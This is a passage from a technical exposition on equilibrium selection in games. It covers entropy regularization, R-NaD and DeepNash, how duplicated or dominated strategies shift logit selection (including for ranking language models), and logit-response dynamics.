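τ[H(x\*) + H(y\*)] + (x\*Ay_τ − x_τAy\*) ≤ τ[H(x_τ) + H(y_τ)].

The term in round brackets is never negative, because x\* guarantees player 1 at least v and y\* holds player 1 to at most v. Dropping it and dividing by τ leaves

H(x_τ) + H(y_τ) ≥ H(x\*) + H(y\*).

The smoothed equilibrium thus has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium. As τ goes to zero, its limit points are Nash equilibria, and they also have at least as much total entropy as any other. Because entropy is strictly concave and the set of Nash equilibria is convex, only one Nash equilibrium has the largest total entropy. The smoothed equilibrium therefore converges to it.

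The same comparison is familiar from linear programming. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, uses it to show that the loss from an entropy penalty is at most proportional to τ, and then proves that the loss falls exponentially in 1/τ below a certain temperature. In the three-row game, where both players' strategies are smoothed, the error in player 1's strategy shrinks only with the square of τ rather than exponentially.

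*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) had already used the maximum-entropy equilibrium to rate computer programs. It sets up a zero-sum game in which one player picks a program and the other picks a task. A program's rating is its average result on the tasks, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. If the game has many equilibria, the ratings can depend on which one the analyst uses, so the paper takes the maximum-entropy equilibrium to make the ratings unique.

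### Other regularizers and unequal temperatures

The proof uses only the continuity and strict concavity of entropy, so any other continuous, strictly concave term selects the equilibrium that maximizes it. For the quadratic term, this is the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. *Secure Transmissions Using Artificial Noise in MIMO Wiretap Interference Channel* (2016), a study of radio transmitters, relies on a more general version of this result, known as Tikhonov regularization. The logarithmic term is minus infinity when any probability is zero, so the argument works for it only if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action, as the three-row game does.

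Each selection in the three-row game is a one-line maximization over p.

| Regularizer | Condition for p | Selected p | Player 1's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 28p = 6 | 3/14 ≈ 0.214 | 21.4%, 42.9%, 35.7% |
| Negative Shannon entropy | (1 − 3p)³ = 4p³ | 1/(3 + ∛4) ≈ 0.218 | 21.8%, 43.6%, 34.6% |
| Logarithmic | 2(1 − 3p) = 3p | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 | 22.2%, 44.4%, 33.3% |

The differences are small here, but they do not come from approximation. Each regularizer has its own exact limit.

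Unequal temperatures, however, do not change the limit. If player 2's temperature is r times player 1's, the proof shows that the limit maximizes H(x) + rH(y) over the equilibria. Any equilibrium strategy of player 1 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of player 2, so H(x) and H(y) can be maximized separately, and the limit is the same for every positive r. The players' relative precision affects only the path to the limit, whereas in the running game it can also affect the limit.

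### A reference strategy in place of uniform play

Maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing relative entropy to uniform play. The analyst can replace uniform play with any reference strategies r and s that use every action. The players then subtract τ times the relative entropy to their reference, KL(x‖r) = Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/rᵢ), and the proof gives

KL(x_τ‖r) + KL(y_τ‖s) ≤ KL(x\*‖r) + KL(y\*‖s).

The limit is therefore the pair of equilibrium strategies with the smallest relative entropy to the references. This is the information projection of the references onto the set of equilibria. For player 1 in the three-row game, it is

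p = 1/(3 + r₃ × ∛(4/(r₁r₂²))).

A reference strategy that puts 80% on Safe and 10% on each of the other two rows leads to p ≈ 0.064, so player 1 still plays Safe 81% of the time. One that puts 80% on Top and 10% on each of the others leads to p ≈ 0.264. Player 1 then plays Top only 26% of the time, because the probability of Top is at most one third in every equilibrium.

If the reference strategies form an equilibrium, they are also the smoothed equilibrium at every temperature, because they incur no penalty and neither player gains by deviating from them. Setting the reference to an equilibrium that uses every action therefore selects that equilibrium, though the analyst must already know it.

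### Learning with a fixed reference

Programs that learn zero-sum games by playing against themselves use the same term for a different reason, which is that their strategies often cycle without it. In matching pennies, if one player shows heads too often, the opponent learns to exploit this, and the first player then learns to show tails. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, proved that under a large class of learning rules, strategies keep returning close to earlier ones when the game has an equilibrium that uses every action. They also proved that a relative-entropy term stops the cycling and makes the strategies approach the smoothed equilibrium at an exponential rate.

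Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple algorithm of this kind, magnetic mirror descent. The "magnet" is the reference strategy r. In each step, a player computes the payoff uᵢ of every action against the opponent's current strategy and then sets

new xᵢ proportional to [xᵢ × rᵢ^(ητ) × exp(ηuᵢ)]^(1/(1 + ητ)),

where η is the step size. The new strategy is a compromise between the old strategy, the magnet and the better actions. When x no longer changes, the formula reduces to xᵢ proportional to rᵢ exp(uᵢ/τ), which is the tilted logit response.

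In games with a single simultaneous move, Sokota and colleagues guarantee convergence if η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. The relative entropy between the smoothed equilibrium and the current strategies then falls by at least a factor of 1 + ητ per step. In the three-row game, with τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed η, it halves at least every 280 steps or so. With τ = 0.01, it is only guaranteed to halve every 28,000 steps. Convergence can therefore be slow at low temperatures, but at a high temperature the result is not close to a Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that with a fixed magnet and a fixed τ, an opponent can always exploit the final strategy to some extent.

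To get around this problem, Sokota and colleagues tried lowering the temperature gradually and, separately, letting the magnet trail behind the current strategy. In small card and board games, both variants approached a Nash equilibrium and did about as well as counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for poker. CFR raises the probability of actions that would have done better in the past and returns the average of all the strategies it has played. An improved version, CFR+, did best. Sokota and colleagues gave no proof for either variant of their method.

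### Moving the reference

Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) keeps the temperature fixed and updates the reference in rounds. In each round, it solves the smoothed game for the current reference and uses the solution as the next reference. The penalty is zero when the solution equals the reference, which happens only at a Nash equilibrium.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with matching pennies at τ = 0.2. Both players' reference policies start at 99.9% heads. After the first round, player 1, who wants to match, shows heads 89.6% of the time, and player 2 shows heads 26.3% of the time. These frequencies are 47% and 39% after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third.

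DeepNash combines R-NaD with a deep neural network to play Stratego, a board game in which the players cannot see the types of each other's pieces. Stratego's game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. DeepNash learned only by playing against itself. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon platform, which put it third in the rankings. The logit form gives every bad move some probability, so DeepNash removes very unlikely moves before it plays.

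Perolat and colleagues (2020) proved that the rounds converge to a Nash equilibrium if every equilibrium uses all actions. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved convergence if at least one equilibrium does, provided that the program solves each round exactly. This theorem covers one case of magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet, although *NashDreamer* states that its authors know of no convergence results for that method. *NashPG* also cites a 2025 benchmark in which R-NaD did worse than ordinary policy-gradient methods. Yu and colleagues suspect that R-NaD's update rule, not its moving reference, caused the poor result.

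### Which equilibrium a moving reference selects

These theorems do not show which equilibrium the rounds reach. The proof for vanishing entropy does not show this either, because the temperature stays fixed here. But if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action, a short argument gives the answer.

In such a game, every equilibrium strategy x\* of player 1 earns exactly v against every action of player 2. If it earned more against some action, player 2 would never use that action in equilibrium. In each round, player 1's new strategy is proportional to the old one times exp(uᵢ/τ). Taking logarithms and averaging them with the weights x\* gives

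Σ x\*ᵢ ln(new xᵢ) = Σ x\*ᵢ ln(old xᵢ) + v/τ − c,

where c does not depend on x\*. The relative entropy KL(x\*‖x) therefore changes by the same amount for all equilibrium strategies, and the one nearest to x stays the same in every round. If the rounds converge, they can only converge to it. From a uniform start, this is the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for optimistic multiplicative weights, a learning rule with no regularizer. Its updates also multiply probabilities by exponentials of payoffs, so the nearest equilibrium stays fixed for the same reason. Other updates preserve a different kind of distance. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* shows that the average strategy under gradient descent reaches the equilibrium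 closest to the starting point. If "closest" refers to ordinary distance, the equilibrium closest to uniform play in the three-row game is p = 3/14, the same as for the quadratic regularizer.

The argument fails if player 2 has an action that no equilibrium uses. Suppose player 1 gets 0 from both rows if player 2 plays Left. If player 2 plays Right, player 1 gets 2 from the upper row and 1 from the lower row. Player 2 always plays Left in equilibrium, and player 1 may mix in any way, so the maximum-entropy equilibrium is an even mixture. Starting from uniform play, the rounds end elsewhere:

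| τ | Player 1's final probability of the upper row |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% |
| 0.25 | 50.2% |
| Limit at 0 | 50.0% |

In the early rounds, player 2 still plays Right occasionally, which favours the upper row. Later rounds keep this advantage because each starts from the result of the one before. The final strategies are an exact Nash equilibrium, but not the most spread-out one.

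### Tests on games with known equilibria

Leal conjectured that R-NaD always reaches the information projection of its first reference. The example with the unused action is a counterexample at a fixed temperature. Leal tested the conjecture in three studies in 2026, all on games small enough to compute payoffs and equilibria exactly.

That study used five matrix games, Kuhn poker and 180 random matrix games. In one of the five matrix games, player 1 has the same equilibrium strategies as in the three-row game. R-NaD reached p = 0.218 in that game, as the theory predicts, while CFR reached 0.293 and CFR+ reached 0.275. Running CFR+ for longer did not bring it closer to 0.218, as its p went from 0.272 at 2,000 iterations to 0.283 at 200,000.

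Each random game added one to three safe rows to a two-by-two game with a single mixed equilibrium. Both R-NaD and CFR+ converged in 162 of the 180 games. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ ended at one with lower entropy in 94% of them. The R-NaD result is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it appears, because all these matrix games have an equilibrium in which both players use every action, so the argument above already implies it. The results for CFR and CFR+ are more informative, since no comparable theory predicts where they end. Leal tested a common explanation, that CFR drifts because it ignores actions with negative regret, and found that removing this feature made the drift worse.

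Leal also measured how much it matters which equilibrium is selected when opponents make mistakes. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's strategy earned more than CFR+'s against every flawed opponent tested, but by less than 0.02 per game. In the matrix games, the differences were between 0.003 and 0.008. These must come from incomplete convergence, since every equilibrium strategy in those games earns exactly the game's value against any opponent. The selection can affect payoffs only if the opponent uses an action that no equilibrium uses.

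### The gap in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player antes 1 and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The only possible bet is 1. In equilibrium, player 1 bets with a jack as a bluff with probability b, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3, bets with a king with probability 3b, and calls with a queen with probability b + 1/3. Player 2 has a unique equilibrium strategy. Leal's measure of how spread out an equilibrium is takes the average entropy over all information sets. The equilibrium that maximizes this measure has b = 0.201, and R-NaD ended at b = 0.180.

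Leal (2026), in *The Curvature Shadow*, argues that this gap is not a real exception. Near its maximum, entropy falls with the square of the distance from the maximum, so

gap ≈ √(2δ/κ),

where δ is the missing entropy and κ is the curvature. R-NaD missed the maximum by only 0.00083, and the curvature is about 4.0, which gives a gap of 0.0204. The measured gap was 0.0205. This agreement explains why a tiny loss of entropy goes with a visible difference in behaviour, but not why R-NaD loses any entropy. Every equilibrium near the maximum satisfies the formula, however the program got there.

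Lowering the temperature gives better evidence. As τ fell from 0.8 to 0.18, the gap shrank from 0.022 to 0.0115, but at 0.1 the program began to cycle, so the study could not show that the gap disappears. Leal suspects that the gap comes from how R-NaD weights information sets reached at different rates, but did not test this. Actions that are unused in equilibrium may also cause it. Player 2 never folds a king in equilibrium but may do so in the early rounds, and in the matrix example this kind of mistake also produces a gap that shrinks with the temperature.

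The target itself also depends on how one measures spread in a game with several moves.

| Measure of spread | Selected b |
|---|---|
| Average entropy over information sets | 0.201 |
| Relative entropy to even choices, weighted by how often play reaches each information set | 0.216 |
| Entropy over complete plans | 0.254 |

The list of complete plans includes betting twice for each card, which favours higher values of b. The reduced normal form merges these duplicates and gives b = 0.201 again. The proof for vanishing entropy applies to both lists, so the predicted b is 0.254 with the complete plans and 0.201 with the reduced ones. The proof does not cover R-NaD, which adds a separate term at each information set and updates its reference policy.

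### Choosing an equilibrium on purpose

The third study, *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026), used the reference to target particular equilibria in Kuhn poker and four matrix games. When the target equilibrium was the first reference and the usual rounds followed, the final strategies missed the target by 0.007 on average. They followed the reference even when the program's own strategy started at a different equilibrium. Most of this success follows from the theory, since an equilibrium used as a reference is already a solution of the smoothed game.

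One matrix game, again with the equilibrium strategies (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), behaved differently near the edge. With a target of p = 0.32, the program reached p = 0.186. Exact updates from a nearly uniform start should have ended between 0.218 and 0.32, so the program probably missed this range because it fitted its strategy only approximately at each step.

The test is harder when the reference is not an equilibrium. The program kept each of 75 such references fixed, and its results differed from the information projection by 0.012 on average and by 0.030 in Kuhn poker. Fixing the reference also left the Kuhn poker strategies exploitable. At the temperatures tested, the two players could together gain between 0.08 and 0.25 by switching to best replies, which is large for a game whose value is −1/18.

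Moving the reference removed almost all of this exploitability but made the result harder to predict. In Kuhn poker, a uniform initial reference led to b = 0.183, compared with 0.216 for the projection under the table's weighted measure. An initial reference tilted towards one kind of action led to b = 0.115 instead of the predicted 0.029.

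## Duplicated and dominated strategies

In Kuhn poker, listing duplicate plans changes how often player 1 bluffs at the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In a coordination game, adding a duplicate strategy can switch the selection from one strict equilibrium to another, even though the players' real options stay the same.

### Listing an action twice

Suppose two players each get 5 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. A is risk-dominant and the game is symmetric, so the logit path leads to A. If B is listed twice, as B₁ and B₂, and the two copies count as matching, uniform play puts a probability of 2/3 on B instead of 1/2.

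Let b be the total probability of the two copies. Each copy has an expected payoff of 4b, and A has 5(1 − b). The copies are equally likely, so a symmetric logit equilibrium satisfies

ln(b/(1 − b)) = ln 2 + λ(9b − 5).

At b = 2/3, the left-hand side is ln 2 and the right-hand side is ln 2 + λ. These are equal only at λ = 0, so the path never returns to b = 2/3 after leaving it. Since b rises at first, it stays above 2/3. The mixed equilibrium has b = 5/9, which is below 2/3, so B is the only Nash equilibrium the path can reach.

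| λ | Probability of B, listed once | Probability of B, listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 91% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% |

The two columns differ only in the term ln 2. This term becomes negligible compared with the payoff term as λ grows, but by then the path is already close to B. When logit is derived from noisy payoffs, the term arises because each listed action has its own independent disturbance, so B has two chances to have the highest noisy payoff.

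If the list contains A j times and B k times, the same argument shows that the path leads to B when k/(j + k) is above 5/9 and to A when it is below. An analyst can therefore obtain either equilibrium by listing its action often enough. Duplicating an action for only one player can be enough to change the selection. In the running game, listing X twice for player 1 alone switches the logit selection from Y to X.

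### Adding a dominated action

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. No player uses such an action in a Nash equilibrium, and adding one to a game does not change the existing equilibria. But it can change which equilibrium the path reaches. The table gives a player's own payoffs in an example by Zhang.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
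|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Player plays B | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Player plays C | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Without C, a player who deviates alone loses 4 at A and 2 at B, so A is risk-dominant and the path leads there. C always pays less than B. With C on the list, however, the logit path leads to B:

| λ | A, without C | A, with C | B, with C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
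| 0.5 | 80% | 19% | 55% | 25% |
| 1 | 98% | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| 2 | 100% | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

This follows from comparing A with C, which both have a payoff of 2 against B. C therefore has the higher payoff whenever 6 times the probability of C exceeds 5 times the probability of A, which is true whenever C is at least as likely as A. The two start out equally likely, so C becomes more likely than A. They can never be equally likely again, because C would then have the higher payoff and would have to be more likely. C is dominated, so its probability goes to zero in the limit. A is less likely than C, so its probability also goes to zero, and only B remains.

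Zhang proved that the same construction works in any two-player symmetric game. For any strict equilibrium in which both players choose the same action, adding a single strictly dominated action can cause that equilibrium to be selected. Assume that all payoffs are positive, and call the action of the desired equilibrium the target. The new action earns as much against the target as the best of the other original actions. Against itself, it earns more than the sum of the payoffs those other actions earn against each other. Against the new action, the target earns even more, while the other original actions earn nothing. The new action then outperforms the other original actions whenever it is at least as common as each of them, so it stays ahead of them until they all disappear together.

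The theorem covers every continuous, monotonic and cumulative response function, as long as both players use the same one, so replacing logit with probit or the logarithmic rule doesn't solve the problem.

Adding a strategy can also change what other methods select. A is half-dominant without C but not with it, since B is the better reply to an opponent who mixes evenly between A and C. Zhang also cites a 2010 result by Kim and Wong that, in a well-known evolutionary model with rare mutations, adding one strategy that all the original strategies dominate can make any strict symmetric equilibrium the long-run outcome.

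### Why a smooth rule cannot ignore copies

In *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, Hilbe (2010) explained the sensitivity to duplicated strategies by the smoothness of the response. The paper starts with a coordination game from Goeree and Holt, in which player 2 also has a safe option, S. The payoffs are in cents.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays H | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|---|
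| Player 1 plays L | 90, 90 | 0, 0 | 160, 40 |
| Player 1 plays H | 0, 0 | 180, 180 | 0, 40 |

Player 2 never uses S in equilibrium, because S pays less than an even mixture of L and H, which averages at least 45 whatever player 1 does. The logit path leads to both players choosing H. But if S is listed twice among player 2's strategies, the path leads to both choosing L, because uniform play then puts a probability of 1/2 on S rather than 1/3, which makes L more attractive to player 1.

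Hilbe then considers formulas that score each of player 1's actions based on the payoffs, for example by its equilibrium probability. Adding copies of player 2's actions should not change the scores, and a strictly dominated action should never have the highest score. Hilbe proves that no differentiable formula meets both requirements.

The proof uses three copies of one of player 2's actions. Suppose one of player 1's payoffs rises by a tiny amount against one copy. Player 2 then has two distinct versions of the action, the old and the new. Player 2 has the same two versions if the payoff rises against two copies instead, so the scores must be the same in both cases. For a differentiable formula, the effect of changing two copies is the sum of the effects of changing each one, so the second change must have no effect. The same reasoning applies to every copy, so changing all three together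 also has no effect. Changing all three is equivalent to changing the payoff in the original game without copies. The scores therefore cannot depend on player 1's payoffs, and the formula cannot identify a dominated action.

This theorem applies to smoothed equilibria at a finite λ. It does not rule out a method that ignores copies when selecting a Nash equilibrium in the limit, because the selection already jumps at some payoffs. For example, the analyst could delete exact copies before tracing the path. But Hilbe points out that deletion seems unjustified once the copies differ even slightly. In the game with payoffs of 5 and 4, changing one copy's payoffs by a thousandth would make it a separate action, and the selection would jump from A to B.

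Hilbe also considers computing the logit equilibria for every equivalent list and reporting the whole set. The result no longer depends on any particular list, but it doesn't select among the strict equilibria, because for each one there is some list that leads to it. Hilbe concludes that differentiable concepts such as quantal response equilibrium work well when the game is clearly specified but are unsuitable for theory, where the modeller chooses the list.

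### Dominated actions in the laboratory

One defence is that people also respond to options they would never choose. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990) tested this in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, using symmetric two-player games with simultaneous moves. Devetag and Ortmann explain in *When and Why?* that six of the games contained the same two-by-two stag hunt. Each of the six also had a third, dominated action, which represented cooperation. In four of these six, both players would have done better by cooperating than at either equilibrium. The subjects played a series of one-shot games with changing partners.

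Subjects mostly avoided the dominated action, and play settled on Nash equilibria. But the payoffs against an opponent who chose the dominated action influenced which equilibrium subjects reached. Cooper and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that dominated strategies are irrelevant.

*Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), an earlier version of the study, found the results consistent with a modified tracing procedure in which players start out believing that the opponent may be cooperative, even if cooperation is dominated. A similar belief would matter in Zhang's game, where B is the better reply if a player thinks that the opponent chooses C with a probability above 1/8 and is otherwise equally likely to choose A or B.

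In *An experiment on coordination in a modified stag hunt game*, Guarnieri, Luzzati and Marchetti later compared a standard stag hunt with a version that had an added dominated strategy. They found that subjects who moved from two options to three became less willing to hunt stags, and those who moved from three to two became more willing to switch to the payoff-dominant choice.

This evidence makes Zhang's theorem less damaging to logit as a model of behaviour, because a theory in which dominated actions never matter would be wrong about these subjects. But the evidence does not show that the logit path gives dominated actions the right weight. The path starts by giving every action the same probability, and real players may well choose a clearly bad action less often than the others.

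The experiments also don't test copies, since a dominated action adds new payoffs that a player might have reason to consider and a copy of B adds none. Hilbe suggests that people might respond to copies anyway, because two safe options that both favour L could draw attention to L. The list of actions would then be part of the game as the players see it. In the laboratory, the instructions largely determine that list. Outside it, the analyst would have to find out how the players themselves divide up their options, which is much harder.

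### Sharing weight among copies

Another reply is to keep the logit path but change where it starts. If the regularizer is relative entropy to a reference strategy, the analyst can give A a weight of 1/2 and each copy of B a weight of 1/4. The term ln 2 then disappears from the equation for b, and the path leads to A again. The split of B's weight between the copies does not matter, because only their total weight appears in the equation.

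The drawback is that the reference now largely determines which equilibrium is selected. In this game, the selected equilibrium is the best reply to the reference, so the path leads to B if the reference gives B more than 5/9 in total and to A if it gives B less. Splitting weight equally between distinct actions is a convention, and the analyst still has to decide which actions count as distinct.

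Sharing weight among copies also doesn't change the weight on Zhang's dominated action, C, because C isn't a copy of another action. The analyst could reduce C's weight separately. If the reference gives C less than 1/8 and divides the rest equally between A and B, the path leads to A. Deleting all strictly dominated actions first has the same effect here, but it also removes the influence that Cooper and colleagues found such actions to have. It also creates a new jump, because an action that is only almost dominated keeps its full weight.

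### Ranking language models with copied prompts

The problem of copies matters in practice when a game is used to rank computer programs. Public leaderboards often compare language models on prompts that users submit, and rate them by Elo, a chess rating system that reflects average performance. If many users submit similar prompts, the skill those prompts test strongly influences the ratings. In a simulation in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), developers who maximized Elo ratings produced models that specialized in the skills most common among the initial prompts.

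Liu and colleagues instead treat evaluation as a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king's payoff lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if its model gives the better answer and negative if it gives the worse one. The rebel gets the negative of the king's payoff, except that it always gets −1 for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player gains when the two answers differ in quality. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king switched to that model at the selected equilibrium.

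This game has many equilibria and isn't zero-sum, so copying a strategy can change the ratings even if we choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Liu and colleagues show this with Chicken, where two drivers each swerve or go straight. Both get 0 if they swerve and −12 if they go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves 11/12 of the time, has a total entropy of 0.574, while the two pure equilibria have zero entropy. When "straight" is listed twice for both drivers, the entropy of the mixed equilibrium rises to 0.689. But an equilibrium in which one driver swerves and the other mixes equally between the two copies has an entropy of 0.693, so the mixed equilibrium is no longer chosen.

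When a zero-sum game has a continuum of equilibria, duplicating a strategy can change its total probability at the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Listing Safe twice in the three-row game raises its total probability from 34.6% to 51.4%. Leal notes that earlier work recommended the maximum-entropy equilibrium partly on the grounds that duplicates do not affect it.

Liu and colleagues therefore follow a path of smoothed equilibria from a reference that takes copies into account. They obtain the reference by maximizing a new measure, affinity entropy, which depends on how similar the actions are. Two actions are similar if they give the player nearly the same payoffs across all combinations of the others' actions. In the version used in the experiments, if every pair of actions is either identical or completely dissimilar, the measure reduces to

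1 − Σ (total probability of each group of copies)².

For A, B₁ and B₂, this measure is largest when A has probability 1/2 and the two copies of B have the other 1/2 between them. It does not depend on how the copies divide their share, so it isn't strictly convex or concave and could not make the best reply unique. Liu and colleagues use it only to set the reference, and the smoothing still comes from relative entropy.

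They tested the method on 500 prompts and 17 language models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini did badly. Gemini's Elo rank had fallen considerably by 250 added prompts, but Gemini remained first under the equilibrium ratings even with 500. When the path started from ordinary uniform play, the equilibrium rankings were no longer invariant to the copies. The test shows that the method resists this kind of manipulation, but not that its ranking is correct, since Gemini may favour its own answers.

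The guarantee covers only exact copies. Liu and colleagues also tested near-copies by adding random changes of up to 0.01 to the copied prompts' payoffs. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 such prompts. Shared starting weight probably doesn't explain this, because the similarity measure was so narrow that it typically treated near-copies as almost completely different from their originals. A more likely reason is that the ratings depend mainly on prompts that separate the strongest models, whereas Elo averages over all prompts.

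A wider measure would group near-copies together, but it would also treat some actions that really differ as partly the same. By Hilbe's theorem, no width can make the smoothed equilibria both differentiable in the payoffs and completely unaffected by copies. The width is also in units of payoff, so its effect, like that of λ, changes if the analyst rescales the payoffs.

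## Logit noise in learning and evolution

The calculations so far follow the smoothed equilibrium as λ rises. The logit rule can also describe people who play a game repeatedly and revise their actions. In the running example, these players spend most of their time at X when λ is high, although the limiting logit equilibrium is Y.

### One revision at a time

The model, logit-response dynamics, goes back to a 1993 paper by Lawrence Blume on players who interact only with their neighbours. In each period, one randomly chosen player looks at the other's current action and picks an action by the logit rule. Suppose both play Y in the running example and λ is 1. If player 2 is chosen, the probability of switching to X is about 27%, because switching lowers player 2's payoff by only 1. If player 2 switches and player 1 is chosen next, X is worth 20 to player 1 and Y is worth 0, so player 1 almost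 certainly switches too.

At any finite λ, the process can reach any pair of actions from any other, so the share of time it spends at each pair converges to a fixed number wherever play began. These shares form the stationary distribution.

| λ | Both play X | Both play Y | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 38.0% | 33.4% | 28.6% |
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 22.9% | 17.0% |
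| 0.2 | 90.8% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the principal branch at λ = 0.2, player 1 plays X only 1% of the time. Some papers, such as *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012), call the stationary distribution the "logit equilibrium". This can be confusing, because in McKelvey and Palfrey's logit equilibrium the players choose independently and know each other's average behaviour. In the process that produces the stationary distribution, each player responds to the other's latest action, so their actions are strongly correlated.

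### Games with a potential

The stationary distribution has a simple formula in an exact potential game. Such a game has a function P of the action profile that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes actions.

Let s and s′ be two profiles that differ only in player i's action. When i revises, the logit rule gives s′ a probability proportional to exp(λuᵢ(s′)) and s a probability proportional to exp(λuᵢ(s)). It does so whether play is now at s or at s′, because the other players' actions are the same. A move from s to s′ is therefore exp(λ[P(s′) − P(s)]) times as likely as a move back. Now suppose that play is at each profile with probability

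π(s) = exp(λP(s)) / (the sum of exp(λP) over all profiles).

Play then moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s, so this is the stationary distribution. As λ grows, the share of time play spends at the profiles with the highest potential approaches one.

Multiplying player 2's payoffs by four turns the running game into an exact potential game. One potential is 20 if both play X, 4 if both play Y, 0 if player 1 plays Y and player 2 plays X, and −56 if player 1 plays X and player 2 plays Y. Both playing X is then exp(16λ) times as likely as both playing Y.

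The original game has no potential. If both players start at X, and then player 1 switches to Y, player 2 switches to Y, player 1 returns to X and player 2 returns to X, the player who switches gains −20, 1, −60 and 19 in turn. These gains add up to −60, but they would add up to zero if the game had a potential. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) shows that the flows cancel under the logit rule only in potential games. A two-by-two coordination game is a potential game exactly when c = 1, and its potential is then highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

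Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, found that the process can fail to select potential maximizers in games with weaker kinds of potential. Selecting them also requires players to revise one at a time. Otherwise, as *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) notes, play in a potential game may not even settle on Nash equilibria. For example, suppose two players each get 1 if their actions differ, and both always revise together. If both are at X, they tend to switch to Y and then back again. In the long run, each of the four action profiles occurs exactly 25% of the time at every λ, so higher precision does not help these players coordinate.

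### Counting the cost of escapes

Even in games without a potential, the payoffs lost through mistakes determine the long-run outcome. A mistake that loses ℓ has a probability of about exp(−λℓ), so at high λ the way out of an equilibrium with the smallest total loss is by far the most common. In the running game, one mistake is enough to leave an equilibrium, because the other player may then follow. The mistake with the smallest loss is player 2's at both equilibria, and it loses 19 at X but only 1 at Y. The odds of X against Y therefore grow roughly like exp(18λ), and only X is stochastically stable, meaning that its share of the time does not go to zero as the noise does.

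At λ = 1, play takes about 15 periods on average to move from Y to X and about 540 million to return. At λ = 10, even leaving Y takes about 88,000 periods, so long-run behavior may emerge too late to matter.

The path method gives a different answer because it leaves out such escapes. At λ = 1 on the principal branch, player 2 plays X 27% of the time. Player 1 responds to this average, which is far below the 75% needed to make X worth playing. In logit-response dynamics, player 1 responds only to the latest action, so if player 2 plays X once by mistake, player 1 responds as if player 2 always played X.

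Staudigl (2012) showed in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* that, with two players, long-run play settles on the equilibrium where the smaller of the two deviation losses is larger. This rule also depends on the payoff scales, though differently from the principal branch. If player 2's payoffs in the running game rose more than twentyfold, the smaller loss at X would be player 1's 20, and the smaller loss at Y would be above 20. Long-run play would then settle on Y, whereas the principal branch would end at X.

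### Populations and the form of the noise

Staudigl also considers two large populations, one for each role, whose members respond to the distribution of actions in the other population. A single mistake is no longer enough to make anyone want to switch. In the running game, three quarters of population 2 must switch from Y to X, at a loss of 1 each, before population 1 wants to follow. With N people in each population, the total loss is 0.75N. Leaving X requires a quarter of population 2 to switch at a loss of 19 each, for a total of 4.75N. In general, the smallest total loss needed to leave X is N(1 − p)(1 − q) times the smaller payoff scale, and the smallest needed to leave Y is Npq times the same scale. The scale cancels out of the comparison, and logit always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

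Probit noise need not do so. Under this noise, the exponent in a mistake's probability grows with the square of the loss, so mistakes with large losses become much rarer than mistakes with small ones. Suppose a match on X pays (5, 48), a match on Y pays (15, 12) and a mismatch pays nothing. X is risk-dominant because the product of its payoffs is 240, compared with 180 for Y. The table applies Staudigl's formulas to this game, and its costs are comparable only within a row.

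| Players and noise | Cost of leaving X | Cost of leaving Y | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, logit | 5 | 12 | Y |
| Two players, equally likely mistakes | 1 | 1 | None |
| Large populations, logit | 4.0N | 3.0N | X |
| Large populations, equally likely mistakes | 0.25N | 0.20N | X |
| Large populations, probit | 9.9N | 19.4N | Y |

The running game is less delicate. All three kinds of noise select X there in large populations.

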